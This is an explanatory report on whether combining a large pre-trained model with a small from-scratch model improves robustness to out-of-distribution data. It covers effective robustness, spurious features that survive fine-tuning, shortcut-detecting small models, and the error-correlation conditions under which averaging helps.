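# Combining a pre-trained model with a small model trained from scratch: does it improve robustness to new data?

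## What is being combined, and what counts as robustness?

Machine learning models usually make more errors on data that differ from the data they were trained on. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) gives two examples. A model trained only on daytime photographs may fail on photographs taken at night, and a model that finds tumours in one hospital's tissue slides may do worse on another hospital's. A model is robust to new data if its accuracy holds up under such changes. One way to try to improve robustness is to combine several models, since one may be right where another is wrong. This report considers combining a large model, already trained on a vast general dataset, with a small model trained only on data for the task. Because the two learn from different data, they may make mistakes on different inputs.

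### One task, three models

For example, *LEVI* (Roh, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on joining the two kinds of model layer by layer, uses ratings from the film website MovieLens. Each record gives a user's number, age, occupation and postal code, and a film's title and number. The model has to predict the user's rating of the film, from 1 to 5. The training data covered the five most popular genres: action, comedy, drama, romance and thriller. The researchers tested the models separately on those five genres and on twelve others, including animation and science fiction.

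New ratings from the five training genres are *in-distribution* (ID) data, which come from the same source as the task's training data. Ratings from the other twelve are *out-of-distribution* (OOD) data, which differ systematically from the training data. Both terms are relative to the training set, so when Roh and colleagues trained on sketches in another experiment, ordinary photographs were among the OOD data.

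There are three ways to get a model for this task. The first is to take a *pre-trained model*, which has already learned from a large general dataset, and keep its weights frozen. Roh and colleagues used T5x, a version of Google's T5 language model. A language model has no built-in way to give star ratings, so you train a new final layer on top of it, which is called *linear probing*. (Some pre-trained models don't need a new layer. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and their captions, can sort pictures into classes given only the class names, which is called *zero-shot* use.) The second way is *fine-tuning*, which continues training the pre-trained model's own weights on the film ratings. The third is to train a model *from scratch*, starting from random weights and using only the film ratings. Such a model has no general knowledge of language, but it can be small, and its designer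 can adapt it to the task, for instance by giving every user and every film its own set of learned numbers.

The usual score for rating predictions is the *root-mean-square error* (RMSE). For m ratings, with true values yᵢ and predictions ŷᵢ,

RMSE = √( Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / m ).

Lower is better, and squaring makes large misses count for more. Three predictions that miss by 0, 1 and 2 stars have an RMSE of √(5/3), or about 1.29. The three kinds of T5x model all came out near that level:

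| T5x model | RMSE, five training genres (ID) | RMSE, twelve other genres (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 1.226 | 1.218 |
| Fine-tuned | 1.175 | 1.268 |
| From scratch | 1.175 | 1.291 |

Linear probing did worst on the familiar genres and best on the unfamiliar ones. This ordering is tentative because each figure is an average of three runs, and the linear-probed model's OOD error varied between runs by about as much as its lead over the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned and from-scratch models also have identical ID figures, including the spread, which may be an error in the published table. The from-scratch model here is T5x with its weights reset to random values, so it is much larger than the small model that the pairing calls for.

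Researchers explain why models differ on new data in terms of features, the properties of an input that a model can use to make its prediction. A *transferable feature* predicts the label in both old and new data, while a *spurious feature* predicts it in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with turtles. People tend to photograph sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land, so a watery background predicts "sea turtle" quite well, but it could mislead a model shown a tortoise in the sea. The shape of the shell is more reliable. Similarly, a hypothetical film-rating model might learn that the word "wedding" in a title goes with high ratings among romances, which wouldn't help it predict ratings for science fiction. A user's habit of rating everything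 generously would probably carry over to the new genre.

### The image test sets

Much of the evidence comes from image classification, where a model chooses one label from a fixed list. The classifier computes a score for each class, called a *logit*. These become probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 67%, 24% and 9%. Accuracy depends only on whether the top class is correct, but the probabilities also show how confident the model is, which matters when two models disagree.

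The standard training set is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Five further collections serve as OOD tests for models trained on it:

- **ImageNetV2**: 10,000 new photographs that Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, gathered by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could.
- **ImageNet-Sketch**: 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 50 for each class, from Wang and colleagues.
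- **ImageNet-R**: 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 of the classes, from Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*.
- **ImageNet-A**: 7,500 unaltered photographs in 200 classes that Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, kept because ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, got them wrong.
- **ObjectNet**: 50,000 photographs that Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, had people take in their own homes, with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints.

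Some of these collections depart from ImageNet much more than others. Accuracy falls by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNetV2, which was meant to match ImageNet, and by 40 to 45 on ObjectNet. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), a study of how vision models inherit robustness, still tests on the first four.

### Effective robustness

Recht and colleagues noticed a regularity in their results. A model's accuracy on the original ImageNet test almost determined its accuracy on ImageNetV2. Across their models, which spanned about a decade of research, the points lay close to a straight line:

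OOD accuracy = 1.11 × ID accuracy − 20.2 (in percent).

Such a line gives a baseline for judging a new model. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed to measure how far a model's OOD accuracy lies above what the line predicts from its ID accuracy, and named that distance *effective robustness*. If β(x) is the OOD accuracy that ordinary models reach when their ID accuracy is x, then a model f has effective robustness

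ρ(f) = OOD accuracy of f − β(ID accuracy of f).

The first row of the table below gives the accuracies that Recht and colleagues measured for ResNet-152. Models A and B are invented.

| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Line's prediction | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 66.7 | +0.3 |
| Model A | 82.0 | 71.0 | 70.8 | +0.2 |
| Model B | 76.0 | 68.0 | 64.2 | +3.8 |

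Compared with ResNet-152, Model A gains four points on the new data and Model B gains one. But any ordinary model with Model A's accuracy on familiar data would show nearly all of that four-point gain. Model B is more accurate than ResNet-152 on new data even though it is slightly less accurate on familiar data, a pattern ordinary models don't show.

In practice, Taori and colleagues fit the line after rescaling both accuracies with the logit function, ln(a / (1 − a)), where a is the accuracy as a fraction. These logits are different from the class scores above. The rescaling keeps predicted accuracies between 0 and 100%, whereas the plain line for ImageNetV2 would predict a negative accuracy for any model below about 18% on ImageNet. They fit the line to 78 standard models, then compared it with the results of models that had special training or extra data. Most methods meant to improve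 robustness gave little or no robustness to naturally occurring changes, and the best results came from models trained on much more data. Even a few points of effective robustness can be a lot. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured 55 pre-trained models after fine-tuning on ImageNet, and none was more than 1.80 points above the line on ImageNetV2, though some were substantially above it on ImageNet-Sketch.

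For someone about to put a model to use, the raw OOD gain is enough, because it shows whether the model will make fewer errors on new data. Effective robustness, the distance from the line, is needed to tell whether a method does anything about the change in the data itself, beyond making the model better all round. The two measures can move in opposite directions. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, tracked pre-trained models during fine-tuning on ImageNet. ID and OOD accuracy both rose, while effective robustness on ImageNetV2 climbed, peaked and then disappeared.

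A model can also stand above the line yet be less accurate on new data than it would be without robustness training. Taori and colleagues took models trained to withstand tiny deliberate changes to images and tested them on neighbouring video frames that look alike to people. On one of the two video test sets, these models averaged 6.7 points above the line. But those built on ResNet-50 were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the hardest frames than without the special training. Taori and colleagues therefore say a useful method should improve both measures. Correcting for ID accuracy is still necessary with newer models. *CNS-Bench*, a 2025 benchmark of gradually worsening image changes, found that larger models were more robust, but partly because their ID accuracy was higher to begin with.

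The line is an observed pattern that does not hold everywhere. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found strong correlations between ID and OOD accuracy on everyday objects, satellite images and wildlife photographs, but weaker ones on some other datasets, including tissue slides. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) compared more than 31,000 fine-tuned networks on 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, and only some of the pairs showed a clear line. In others, models with nearly equal ID accuracy had very different OOD accuracy, or the two accuracies seemed unrelated. On ImageNet-A, a single straight line is a poor baseline because the trend bends sharply at the accuracy of ResNet-50, the model used to select the images. Below the bend, models score close to chance, and above it each extra point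 on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A.

A more serious difficulty arises when the models being compared have different training data, as a pre-trained and a from-scratch model always do. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models looked more robust on ImageNetV2 when ImageNet was the ID test, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the ID test came from YFCC. In each case, the models trained on the other dataset had low ID accuracy, so the line predicted low OOD accuracy for them, which they easily exceeded. Shi and colleagues replaced the line with a plane that predicts OOD accuracy from both ID tests. For models trained on LAION, another set of captioned web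 images, this reduced average effective robustness over four OOD tests from 5.96 points to zero.

Their remedy requires knowing what every model was trained on, which outsiders often do not know for large commercial models. It is also unclear whether the standard tests are still new to such models. Hendrycks and colleagues, who built ImageNet-R, pointed out that Instagram, the source of one large pre-training set, is full of renditions, while ImageNet's annotators had instructions to leave out paintings and drawings. Comparing a combination with its own pre-trained member avoids part of the problem, because both use the same pre-training data.

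*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* defines "effective robustness" as OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy, so its figures cannot be compared with those from papers that measure it as distance from a line. For film ratings, Roh and colleagues report plain RMSE on each set of genres, so an improvement there is a raw gain.

### Three ways to combine models

*Output averaging* runs each model separately and takes the mean of their predictions, so ratings of 3 and 4 stars become 3.5. The models can differ in size and design. With classifiers, one can average the probabilities or the logits.

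*Weight averaging* takes the mean of each parameter across the models to make a single model, which is run once. For example, "model soups" average several fine-tuned versions of one model. The parameters must correspond, so the method can combine a fine-tuned model with the pre-trained model it came from, but not a large language model with a small network of another design.

*Joining internal features* combines the models before either makes a final prediction. Small additional layers take what the models compute internally and learn to make the prediction from it. LEVI gives these layers the output of a small model trained from scratch and the outputs of several layers of a large pre-trained model.

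For all three, the question is whether, and under what conditions, a large pre-trained model makes fewer errors on OOD data when combined with a from-scratch model than it does alone. The pair should beat the better of its two members. It should also beat two fine-tuned models combined in the same way, since otherwise the benefit may come from having any second model. Where a trend line exists, it matters whether the pair rises above the line or only moves further along it.

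## Why would a pre-trained model and a from-scratch model fail on different inputs?

Combining two models gains nothing if they make the same mistakes. A pre-trained model and a from-scratch model might make different mistakes because each learns spurious features from its own training data. Roh and colleagues build on this idea in an argument about what fine-tuning does and doesn't change in a model.

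### Spurious features from two sources

Consider a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. With two features, its prediction is

ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

Suppose that x₁ is spurious and x₂ is transferable. Training adjusts the weights to reduce error on the task's data. If x₁ helps to predict the label there, a model trained from scratch will end up with a non-zero w₁, because the data contain no sign that x₁ will be unreliable later. Roh and colleagues state this as Lemma 1, which summarises earlier theoretical work.

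Lemma 2, credited to Xue and colleagues, concerns a pre-trained model that already has a non-zero w₁ and is fine-tuned on data where x₁ is always zero. If the model learns by reducing its squared error, each example changes w₁ by an amount proportional to (ŷ − y)x₁. Since x₁ is zero, w₁ keeps its pre-trained value however long fine-tuning continues. The fine-tuned model therefore keeps a spurious feature that its fine-tuning data never contained. The exception is training with weight decay, a common option that steadily shrinks all the weights, including w₁.

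Corollary 3 combines the two lemmas. Suppose the pre-trained model relies on a spurious feature x₁ that is absent from the task's data, and the task's data contain a different spurious feature, x₃. Fine-tuning leaves w₁ unchanged and gives w₃ a non-zero value, so the fine-tuned model relies on both features. It may then do worse on new data than either the original pre-trained model, which relies only on x₁, or a from-scratch model, which relies only on x₃.

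Roh and colleagues illustrate this with photographs of ducks. Most of the ducks in the task's data are white, so a model can learn that white birds are ducks. The pre-trained model has learned to use backgrounds, which are often useful but unreliable here, since ducks and other animals share ponds and grass. The from-scratch model might then misclassify a brown duck on a pond, while the pre-trained one might misclassify a white duck in a car park. The fine-tuned model could get either wrong.

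The argument assumes that the two sets of spurious features do not overlap. If most ducks in the pre-training data were also white, both models might miss the brown duck, and combining them would not help. Roh and colleagues leave that case to existing research on spurious correlations. The assumption is hard to check because people who fine-tune a model usually can't inspect its pre-training data.

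The duck example also fits Lemma 2 imperfectly. The lemma applies only to features that are zero throughout the task's data, but every photograph has a background, so fine-tuning can change the weights on background features. If the task's data showed ducks and other birds against the same backgrounds, training would tend to reduce the model's reliance on the background.

Hadi Salman and colleagues conclude in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) that biases from pre-training tend to survive fine-tuning, even when the new data don't contain them. In one of their experiments, described by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a model was pre-trained on ImageNet, which has a tennis ball class, and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes that don't include tennis balls. The fine-tuned model was still highly sensitive to tennis balls in a picture, while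 a model trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 was not.

How much pre-trained bias survives fine-tuning depends on the model and the data. *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning* (2023) found that two models pre-trained on large datasets started with the most gender bias and kept the most of it, while ResNet18, a shallower network, mostly took on the biases of the new dataset. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, also found that fine-tuned models can inherit biases, but fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data could correct them, often with little loss in performance. This is consistent with Lemma 2, since training can change the weight on a feature once that feature is active in the training data. However, this kind of correction requires knowing which feature to correct, and adding a from-scratch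 model does not.

Roh and colleagues' results only partly support the corollary. On film ratings, the fine-tuned model's OOD error was between those of the linear-probed and from-scratch models. On Amazon products unlike the books in the training data, the fine-tuned model had the highest error of the three, with an RMSE of 2.03, compared with 1.76 for the linear-probed model and 1.49 for the from-scratch model.

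### What the starting weights determine

Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove a more general result, for logistic regression, a linear model that chooses between two labels. Each input x is a list of d numbers, and each label y is −1 or 1. Training looks for the weights w that minimise the loss

L(w) = Σ ln(1 + e^(−y(w·x))),

where w·x is the sum of each feature times its weight. The theorem has two conditions:

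- **The training inputs all lie in a subspace W with fewer than d dimensions.** In some directions, in other words, the task's data contain nothing. A feature that is always zero is the simplest case. Another is a pair of features that always have equal values, so that the data never show what one does without the other.
- **The loss has a minimum.** This rules out data that a linear boundary separates perfectly, because larger and larger weights would then keep lowering the loss.

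If these conditions hold and the learning rate is suitable, gradient descent (repeatedly adjusting the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest) arrives at

ŵ = w\* + the part of w_init perpendicular to W.

w_init is the starting weights, and w\* depends only on the task's data. In the proof, each example changes the weights only along its input x, so every training step stays inside W and can't alter the part of the weights perpendicular to it. Inside W, the loss is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, so training reaches the same w\* from any start.

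Suppose the training data are four inputs of (0, 1), three labelled 1 and one labelled −1, and four inputs of (0, −1), three labelled −1 and one labelled 1. The best value for w₂ is ln 3, or about 1.10, which gives each input's more common label a probability of 75%. The data contain no information about w₁.

| Model | Starting weights | Final weights | Probability of label 1 for (0, 1) | Probability of label 1 for (−1, 1) |
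|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, starting at zero | (0, 0) | (0, 1.10) | 75% | 75% |
| Pre-trained | (2, 0.5) | (2, 1.10) | 75% | 29% |

The two models agree on every input whose first feature, x₁, is zero, as it was throughout training. They disagree about (−1, 1), where the pre-trained model is right if x₁ is transferable, because pre-training supplied knowledge that the task's data could not. If x₁ is spurious, the pre-trained model is wrong, which is the tennis-ball problem. The same mechanism therefore explains both the benefits and the faults of pre-training.

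The theorem also applies to real from-scratch models, which start from random weights. In directions that the task's data never cover, a from-scratch model's behaviour comes from those starting weights. It doesn't share the pre-trained model's faults there, but it has also learned nothing about those directions, so its disagreement with the pre-trained model is not always useful.

The theorem covers only linear models. A deep network learns its own features as it trains, and training on one kind of input can change its behaviour on others. The theorem is therefore only a guide to what to expect from deep networks, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues then tested that expectation.

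### Changes inside and outside the range of the training data

If the theorem carries over to deep networks, pre-training should help with inputs unlike any in the task's data but do little about biases within that data. To test this, Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shift. In an *in-support* shift, every new input could reasonably have come from the same source as the training data, and only how often each kind of input appears has changed. For example, 90% of the cats in the training photographs might be indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors, with the proportions reversed in the new photographs. In an *out-of-support* shift, some inputs are of a kind absent from the training data, such as night-time photographs when the model was trained only on daytime ones.

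The research began with a puzzle about the 55 fine-tuned models, which had little effective robustness on ImageNetV2 but in some cases a lot on ImageNet-Sketch. Effective robustness was measured against a trend line fitted to 78 models trained from scratch. Insufficient scale did not seem to explain the ImageNetV2 result, since the largest of the 55 had a billion parameters and was pre-trained on two billion captioned images.

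They then made four artificial shifts by altering ImageNet. Two were in-support:

- In half of the training images, a colour tint matched the class. In the new images, all tints were random.
- Some classes were rarer than others in training, and the frequencies were reversed in the new data.

The other two shifts were out-of-support. One added random tints to new images after training without tints, and the other turned new images upside down. The researchers trained a vision transformer from scratch and recorded its accuracy at successive stages to draw the trend line. They compared it with two pre-trained transformers of the same size, each fine-tuned in three ways. The pre-trained models had substantial effective robustness on the out-of-support shifts but almost none on the in-support ones.

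Pre-training did help in one case, when the tint matched the class in 90% of the training images. The researchers suggest that randomly tinted images were so rare in this training set that they were almost a new kind of input, and that the pre-trained models learned more from the few available.

Natural shifts mix both kinds of change, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell ImageNet photographs from those in each OOD collection, and used it to pick out the new images that could pass for ImageNet ones. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, pre-trained models had much higher effective robustness on the images that looked new than on those that could pass for ImageNet ones. The gap remained after they matched the two groups for difficulty, but the groups were very unequal in size, with only 162 of more than 50,000 sketches passing for ImageNet images. On ImageNetV2, effective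 robustness was low in both groups, perhaps because its images are harder than the originals but not very different in kind.

These experiments compare overall accuracy rather than errors on individual images. Two models could both get 70% of the new images right and still fail on different ones. Models with similar accuracy on ordinary images can also differ greatly on other images. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, trained networks to withstand tiny deliberate changes to CIFAR-10 images. On unaltered images, the pre-trained network scored 87.1% and the from-scratch network 87.3%. On altered images, the pre-trained network scored 57.4% and the from-scratch network 45.8%.

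Cohen-Wang and colleagues examined individual images in one experiment, which used satellite photographs. The training photographs dated from 2002 to 2012 and included few from some regions of the world, while the new ones dated from 2016 and 2017. The researchers took a from-scratch model as the baseline and tried two remedies separately, pre-training and retraining the final layer on data balanced between groups to counter bias. Each corrected some of the baseline's errors, but the two sets of corrected images overlapped little. At least on this task, then, pre-training changes which inputs a model gets wrong, and many of the errors it leaves come from bias in the data.

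### Which faults can a from-scratch model offset?

The lemmas and the theorem suggest where each kind of model should get its faults:

| Model | Faults from pre-training | Faults from the task's data |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, zero-shot | Yes | No |
| Pre-trained, linear probing | Yes | Some, through the new final layer |
| Fine-tuned | Those that the task's data leave untouched | Yes |
| From scratch | No | Yes |

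A from-scratch model can offset faults that a fine-tuned model inherited from pre-training, because it never acquired them. But both models are trained on the task's data, so they share any bias in it. If nearly all the cats in that data are indoors, both models can learn to associate cats with sofas and may then fail to recognize a cat in a garden.

A pre-trained model and a from-scratch model can share a bias when both are trained on the same data. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a model can use gender as a clue to hair colour and fail on blond men. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning a pre-trained CLIP model on CelebA gave little effective robustness over training from scratch. When they instead fine-tuned the same model on just 64 images of women, made up of original photographs and a copy of each edited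 to have the opposite hair colour, it was accurate and had high effective robustness. From-scratch models also became more robust with this kind of data, but needed many more examples to reach a comparable accuracy.

The from-scratch model may even be the more biased of the two. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) measured how much models rely on where things appear in an image. Fine-tuned models relied on position slightly less than from-scratch ones. They were also more accurate, by a wider margin on datasets with more position bias.

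A zero-shot model is a more promising choice for countering bias in the task's data, because it was never trained on that data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues make this point about combining a zero-shot model with a fine-tuned one. Linear probing offers less protection because, although the pre-trained features stay fixed, the new final layer is trained on the task's data and can put weight on features that are spuriously correlated with the label there.

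It therefore matters whether the pre-trained model is zero-shot or fine-tuned. A zero-shot model and a from-scratch model could each offset the other's faults. If the pre-trained model is fine-tuned, help can come only from the from-scratch model, which may correct faults inherited from pre-training. The fine-tuned model has no special protection against the from-scratch model's faults.

### Small models as shortcut detectors

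Another reason to doubt that a small from-scratch model makes a good partner is that small models can be especially prone to *shortcuts*, spurious features that are easy to learn. Researchers who study dataset bias exploit this tendency by training a simple model to find the shortcuts and using it to steer a larger model away from them. They then discard the simple model.

Much of this research uses *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. A standard training set, MNLI, has about 400,000 pairs. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) explains that people paid to write contradictions often just negated the premise. A model can therefore do well by answering "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "not". It can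 also answer "implied" whenever the sentences share most of their words, but that answer is wrong for "The man hit a dog" and "The dog hit a man".

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, describe a method in two stages. They first train a *bias-only model* that has access only to the suspected shortcut, for instance to how many words the sentences share. They then freeze it and train the main model as one half of a pair. If the bias-only model gives the classes probabilities b and the main model gives them probabilities p, the pair's prediction is

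p̂ = softmax(log p + log b).

Softmax converts scores into probabilities, as described earlier, so the formula amounts to multiplying the two models' probabilities for each class and rescaling the results to add up to 1. This method is called a *product of experts*. Training changes only the main model, to reduce the pair's error.

On a question with two possible answers, a main model that is still undecided gives each 50%, so the pair's prediction matches the bias-only model's. If the bias-only model gives the correct answer 90%, the main model learns little from the example, because the gradient on its logit has a magnitude of only 0.1, compared with 0.5 if it were training alone. If the bias-only model gives the correct answer only 10%, the pair is badly wrong, and the magnitude rises to 0.9, which moves the main model strongly towards the correct answer. The main model therefore learns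 mostly from examples where the shortcut fails. At test time it is used without the bias-only model.

He and colleagues arrived at the same formula differently, by trying to make the main model learn what the biased model leaves unexplained. Such methods can work well. When Clark and colleagues tested a reading-comprehension model on passages with misleading sentences added, a refined version of their method raised its score from 42.5 to 51.8, although its score on ordinary passages fell from 80.6 to 75.9. The gain may be somewhat overstated, because they chose one of the method's settings using the test data.

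These methods need someone to identify the shortcut first. In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) removed that requirement by using a small general-purpose model, which they expected to find shortcuts unaided. Their small model was a version of the language model BERT with 4 million parameters, and their main model was BERT-base, with 110 million. They trained both on MNLI and tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which the two sentences share most of their words. The premise implies the hypothesis in half of the pairs.

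| Model | Accuracy on MNLI | HANS, implied | HANS, not implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 66.9% | 99.8% | 0.4% |
| BERT-base, ordinary training | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% |
| BERT-base, product of experts | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% |

The small model predicted that the premise implied the hypothesis for almost every HANS pair. It was also confident in its mistakes. The researchers examined 1,000 training examples that it got wrong with high confidence. In nearly half, it had wrongly predicted a contradiction, almost always when the hypothesis contained a negation. In about half, it had wrongly predicted an implication, usually when the sentences shared many words.

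The product-of-experts formula picks the same class as averaging the two models' logits, so the debiasing methods in effect average the models' outputs during training and then discard the small model, which carries the shortcut. Keeping the small model would bring the shortcut back. Suppose BERT-base gives the right answer a probability of 60% on a HANS sentence pair and the small model gives it 2%. Averaging the probabilities gives the right answer 31%, so the combined model gets wrong an example that BERT-base alone got right. The two models do make different errors here, but nearly all the extra errors come from the small model.

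### When a small model has something to add

The debiasing results do not show that every small model is a liability. Sanh and colleagues' small model was pre-trained, so its failures reflect its size and the bias in MNLI, and provide little evidence about training from scratch. Clark and colleagues gave their bias-only models only the information needed for a shortcut, whereas a small model that sees the whole input has more information to use.

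Large models can learn shortcuts too. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers*, tried bias-only models of several sizes and found that no single size was best. One task was to decide whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. BERT-base, which is as large as the main model, was the best bias-only model for stopping the main model from guessing from the claim alone. With it, the main model reached 89.8% accuracy on examples where that shortcut fails, against 86.9% with the smallest BERT. The smallest BERT was best for preventing guesses from the evidence alone, with 96.0% against 93.9%, though that difference is not much larger than the variation between runs. The researchers trained the bias-only models on examples selected to contain the shortcut, so these figures show which models can learn it, not which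 would rely on it most in ordinary training.

Small models also learn useful information. He et al. point out that a model that ignores word order can still detect which words are present, which is some evidence of what a sentence means. They therefore don't attribute all of such a model's accuracy to bias. Sanh et al. had the same problem when they replaced their small model with one of 41 million parameters. The main model, trained to avoid everything the larger helper had learned, reached 97% on HANS pairs where the first sentence doesn't imply the second, but only 3% on pairs where it does, and 28% on MNLI. It had unlearned much of the task along with the shortcut. On reading comprehension, they improved results on misleading passages by mixing ordinary training back in, and they suggest that the small model had learned useful information there.

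Roh and colleagues answer more specifically that a small model can have a design suited to the task. Their T5x language model receives each film-rating record as a sentence that ends by asking for the rating. Pre-training on general text gives it no information about a particular user, such as user 138. Their small network has a separate list of learned numbers for each user and each film, a standard design for recommendations, so it can learn user 138's tendency to score films highly directly from the ratings. In their tests, this small network alone had lower error than the fine-tuned T5x on both familiar and unfamiliar genres.

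The design is limited on films that never appear in the training data, by the same reasoning as Lemma 2. Training never adjusts the list of numbers for such a film, so they stay at their random starting values. The small network's contribution must then come mostly from what it has learned about the user.

The reply is weaker for images, where Roh and colleagues use a four-layer convolutional network that receives the same pixels as the large pre-trained model. The small network has no obvious advantage like the one that separate numbers for each user provide. It might still avoid some of the large model's inherited faults, but with so few layers and only the task's data to learn from, it could also learn whatever shortcuts those data offer. One can check for this by testing the small model alone on data where a likely shortcut fails. If it scores well below chance, as Sanh and colleagues'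 model did on HANS, averaging it with the large model is likely to do harm.

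## When does averaging two models reduce error?

Averaging two models that make different errors can give better predictions than either model alone, but averaging a good model with a poor one can make predictions worse. The result depends on how accurate each model is and how correlated their errors are. For numerical predictions, such as film ratings, a short formula gives the exact conditions under which averaging reduces error. For classification, the result also depends on how confident each model is.

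### The error-correlation condition

Suppose two models predict the same ratings. On each record, let e₁ and e₂ be their errors, meaning the prediction minus the true rating. The average of the two predictions then has the error (e₁ + e₂)/2. Call the RMSE of the better model a and that of the weaker model b. Squaring the average's error and taking the mean over all records gives

squared error of the average = (a² + b² + 2rab) / 4,

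where r is the error correlation, the mean of e₁ × e₂ divided by ab. If the models always miss in the same direction and in the same proportion, r is 1. If their errors are unrelated, and neither model is too high or too low overall, r is 0. Unlike an ordinary correlation coefficient, this r also counts a bias that both models share, such as rating every film half a star too high.

The average beats the better model when its squared error is below a², which means

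b² + 2rab < 3a².

If the two models are equally good, averaging them reduces error whenever r is below 1. The weaker the second model is, the lower r has to be.

A plain average gives both models half the weight, which is seldom ideal if one is better. Bates and Granger (1969) studied how to choose the weights when they combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers. The squared error is lowest when the weaker model's share is

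w = (a² − rab) / (a² + b² − 2rab).

This share is positive only if r is below a/b. Above that point, the best combination subtracts a little of the weaker model's prediction. If negative weights are not allowed, it is best to use the better model alone.

| Error correlation r | RMSE of the average of two equally good models, compared with one | Plain average beats the better model if b is below | Weaker model earns a positive share if b is below |
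|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 1.73a | no limit |
| 0.5 | 87% | 1.30a | 2a |
| 0.9 | 97% | 1.05a | 1.11a |

When two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging the models reduces error by less than 3% even if they are equally good. At the same correlation, if one model is 10% worse than the other, the plain average is worse than the better model alone.

Bates and Granger's data show a typical case. In their first table, which *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) reproduces, the two forecasts have mean squared errors of 196 and 188, and their average has an error of 150. These values imply an error correlation of about 0.56. Averaging cancels errors in opposite directions, but when both forecasts are too low, the average's error falls between theirs. In December, for example, the errors were −13 and −7, so the average missed by 10, which was worse than the better forecast.

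The same condition applies to the T5x models, whose RMSEs appear in the first two sections. On unfamiliar film genres, averaging the linear-probed and from-scratch models would give a lower error than the linear-probed model alone if r were below about 0.89. On unfamiliar Amazon products, averaging the fine-tuned model with the much more accurate from-scratch model would improve on the from-scratch model alone only if r were below about 0.42.

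Some of the error on such data is noise that no model could predict, since a person might give the same film 3 stars one day and 4 the next. Both models' errors include this noise, which raises r. If it made up 80% of each model's squared error, r would be 0.8 even if the rest of their errors were uncorrelated. Noise doesn't affect whether averaging helps, because it adds the same amount to the squared error of the average and of the better model. But it makes any improvement a smaller percentage of the total error.

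All these quantities refer to the data the models will be used on. For OOD data, a, b and r are usually unknown when someone has to choose the weights. Even in economic forecasting, where past errors are available, weights estimated from them often do worse than a plain average, partly because the estimates are inaccurate.

### Measuring disagreement without labels

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, looked at the same problem in terms of how much the models disagree. Their result, the *ambiguity decomposition*, holds for every single prediction. With two models, it says

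squared error of the average = mean of the two squared errors − (difference between the predictions)² / 4.

Suppose the true rating is 4 and the models predict 3 and 4.5. Their squared errors are 1 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.625. The predictions differ by 1.5, so the formula subtracts 1.5²/4 = 0.5625, which leaves 0.0625. This matches the squared error of the average prediction, 3.75. If the models predict 3 and 2 instead, their squared errors are 1 and 4, and the average prediction has a squared error of 2.25. This is lower than the mean of 2.5 but higher than the first model's squared error of 1.

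Because the subtracted term is never negative, the squared error of the averaged prediction is never higher than the mean of the two models' squared errors. But someone who already has a good model wants to beat that model, which requires the mean squared difference between the two models' predictions to be more than 2(b² − a²). This is the earlier condition in another form.

The decomposition is useful in practice because one can measure disagreement without labels. Running both models on a batch of unlabelled new data is enough to calculate exactly how far the average's squared error falls below the mean of the two models' squared errors. Checking whether the average beats the better model still takes some labels, because a and b are unknown without them.

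### A worked example with five features

Roh and colleagues give a small linear example in which fine-tuning produces the worst of three models. The true answer y is 1 or −1. Features x₂, x₃ and x₄ are transferable, and the ideal model sums them. Features x₁ and x₅ are spurious. The pre-trained model relies on x₁, and the task's data contain a misleading pattern in x₅.

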